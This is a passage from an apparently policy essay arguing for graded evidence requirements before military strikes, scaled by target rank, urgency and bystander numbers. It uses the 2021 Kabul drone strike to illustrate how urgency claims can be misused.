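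| Low-ranking fighter away from combat | The same as above, and no waiver for lack of staff | The military loses little if he escapes |
| Launcher preparing to fire | Direct observation, plus any second sensor that can report in time | Waiting may cost lives |
| Attacker already firing at troops | Direct observation | The attack itself shows what the target is |

Nominations based on patterns of behavior need the most corroboration because the evidence is indirect. Changing phones often is not an attack, for example, and many civilians in a war have to do it. By contrast, when a soldier sees someone carrying a rocket to a launch site, the conduct itself is evidence that the person is a lawful target.

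The stricter rule for low-ranking fighters reverses the priority of the Israeli officer who would have saved analysts' time for senior commanders. A military will struggle to justify bombing a house to kill a man it considers too unimportant for two hours of an analyst's time. In Wolf's terms, a slow check is easier to justify for a junior militant because missing the chance to strike him matters less militarily.

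The rule should consider the number of people nearby as well as the target's rank, and require more evidence as that number rises for targets of any rank. A strike on a senior commander may put more bystanders at risk, for example if he is meeting others in an apartment building, and a mistake would then kill more civilians. An urgent strike on a commander might justify a shorter check, but his importance does not make the identification more likely to be right.

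Grading strikes gives staff an incentive to put them in the easiest category. US Central Command first described the August 2021 Kabul strike as self-defense against an imminent threat, and its officers sincerely feared another attack on the airport. Yet drones had followed the car for eight hours. The independent certifier should judge how long staff actually had to look for another source, and the minimum should depend on that time. In Kabul, the team could have used part of the eight hours to find out who owned the car and where he worked.
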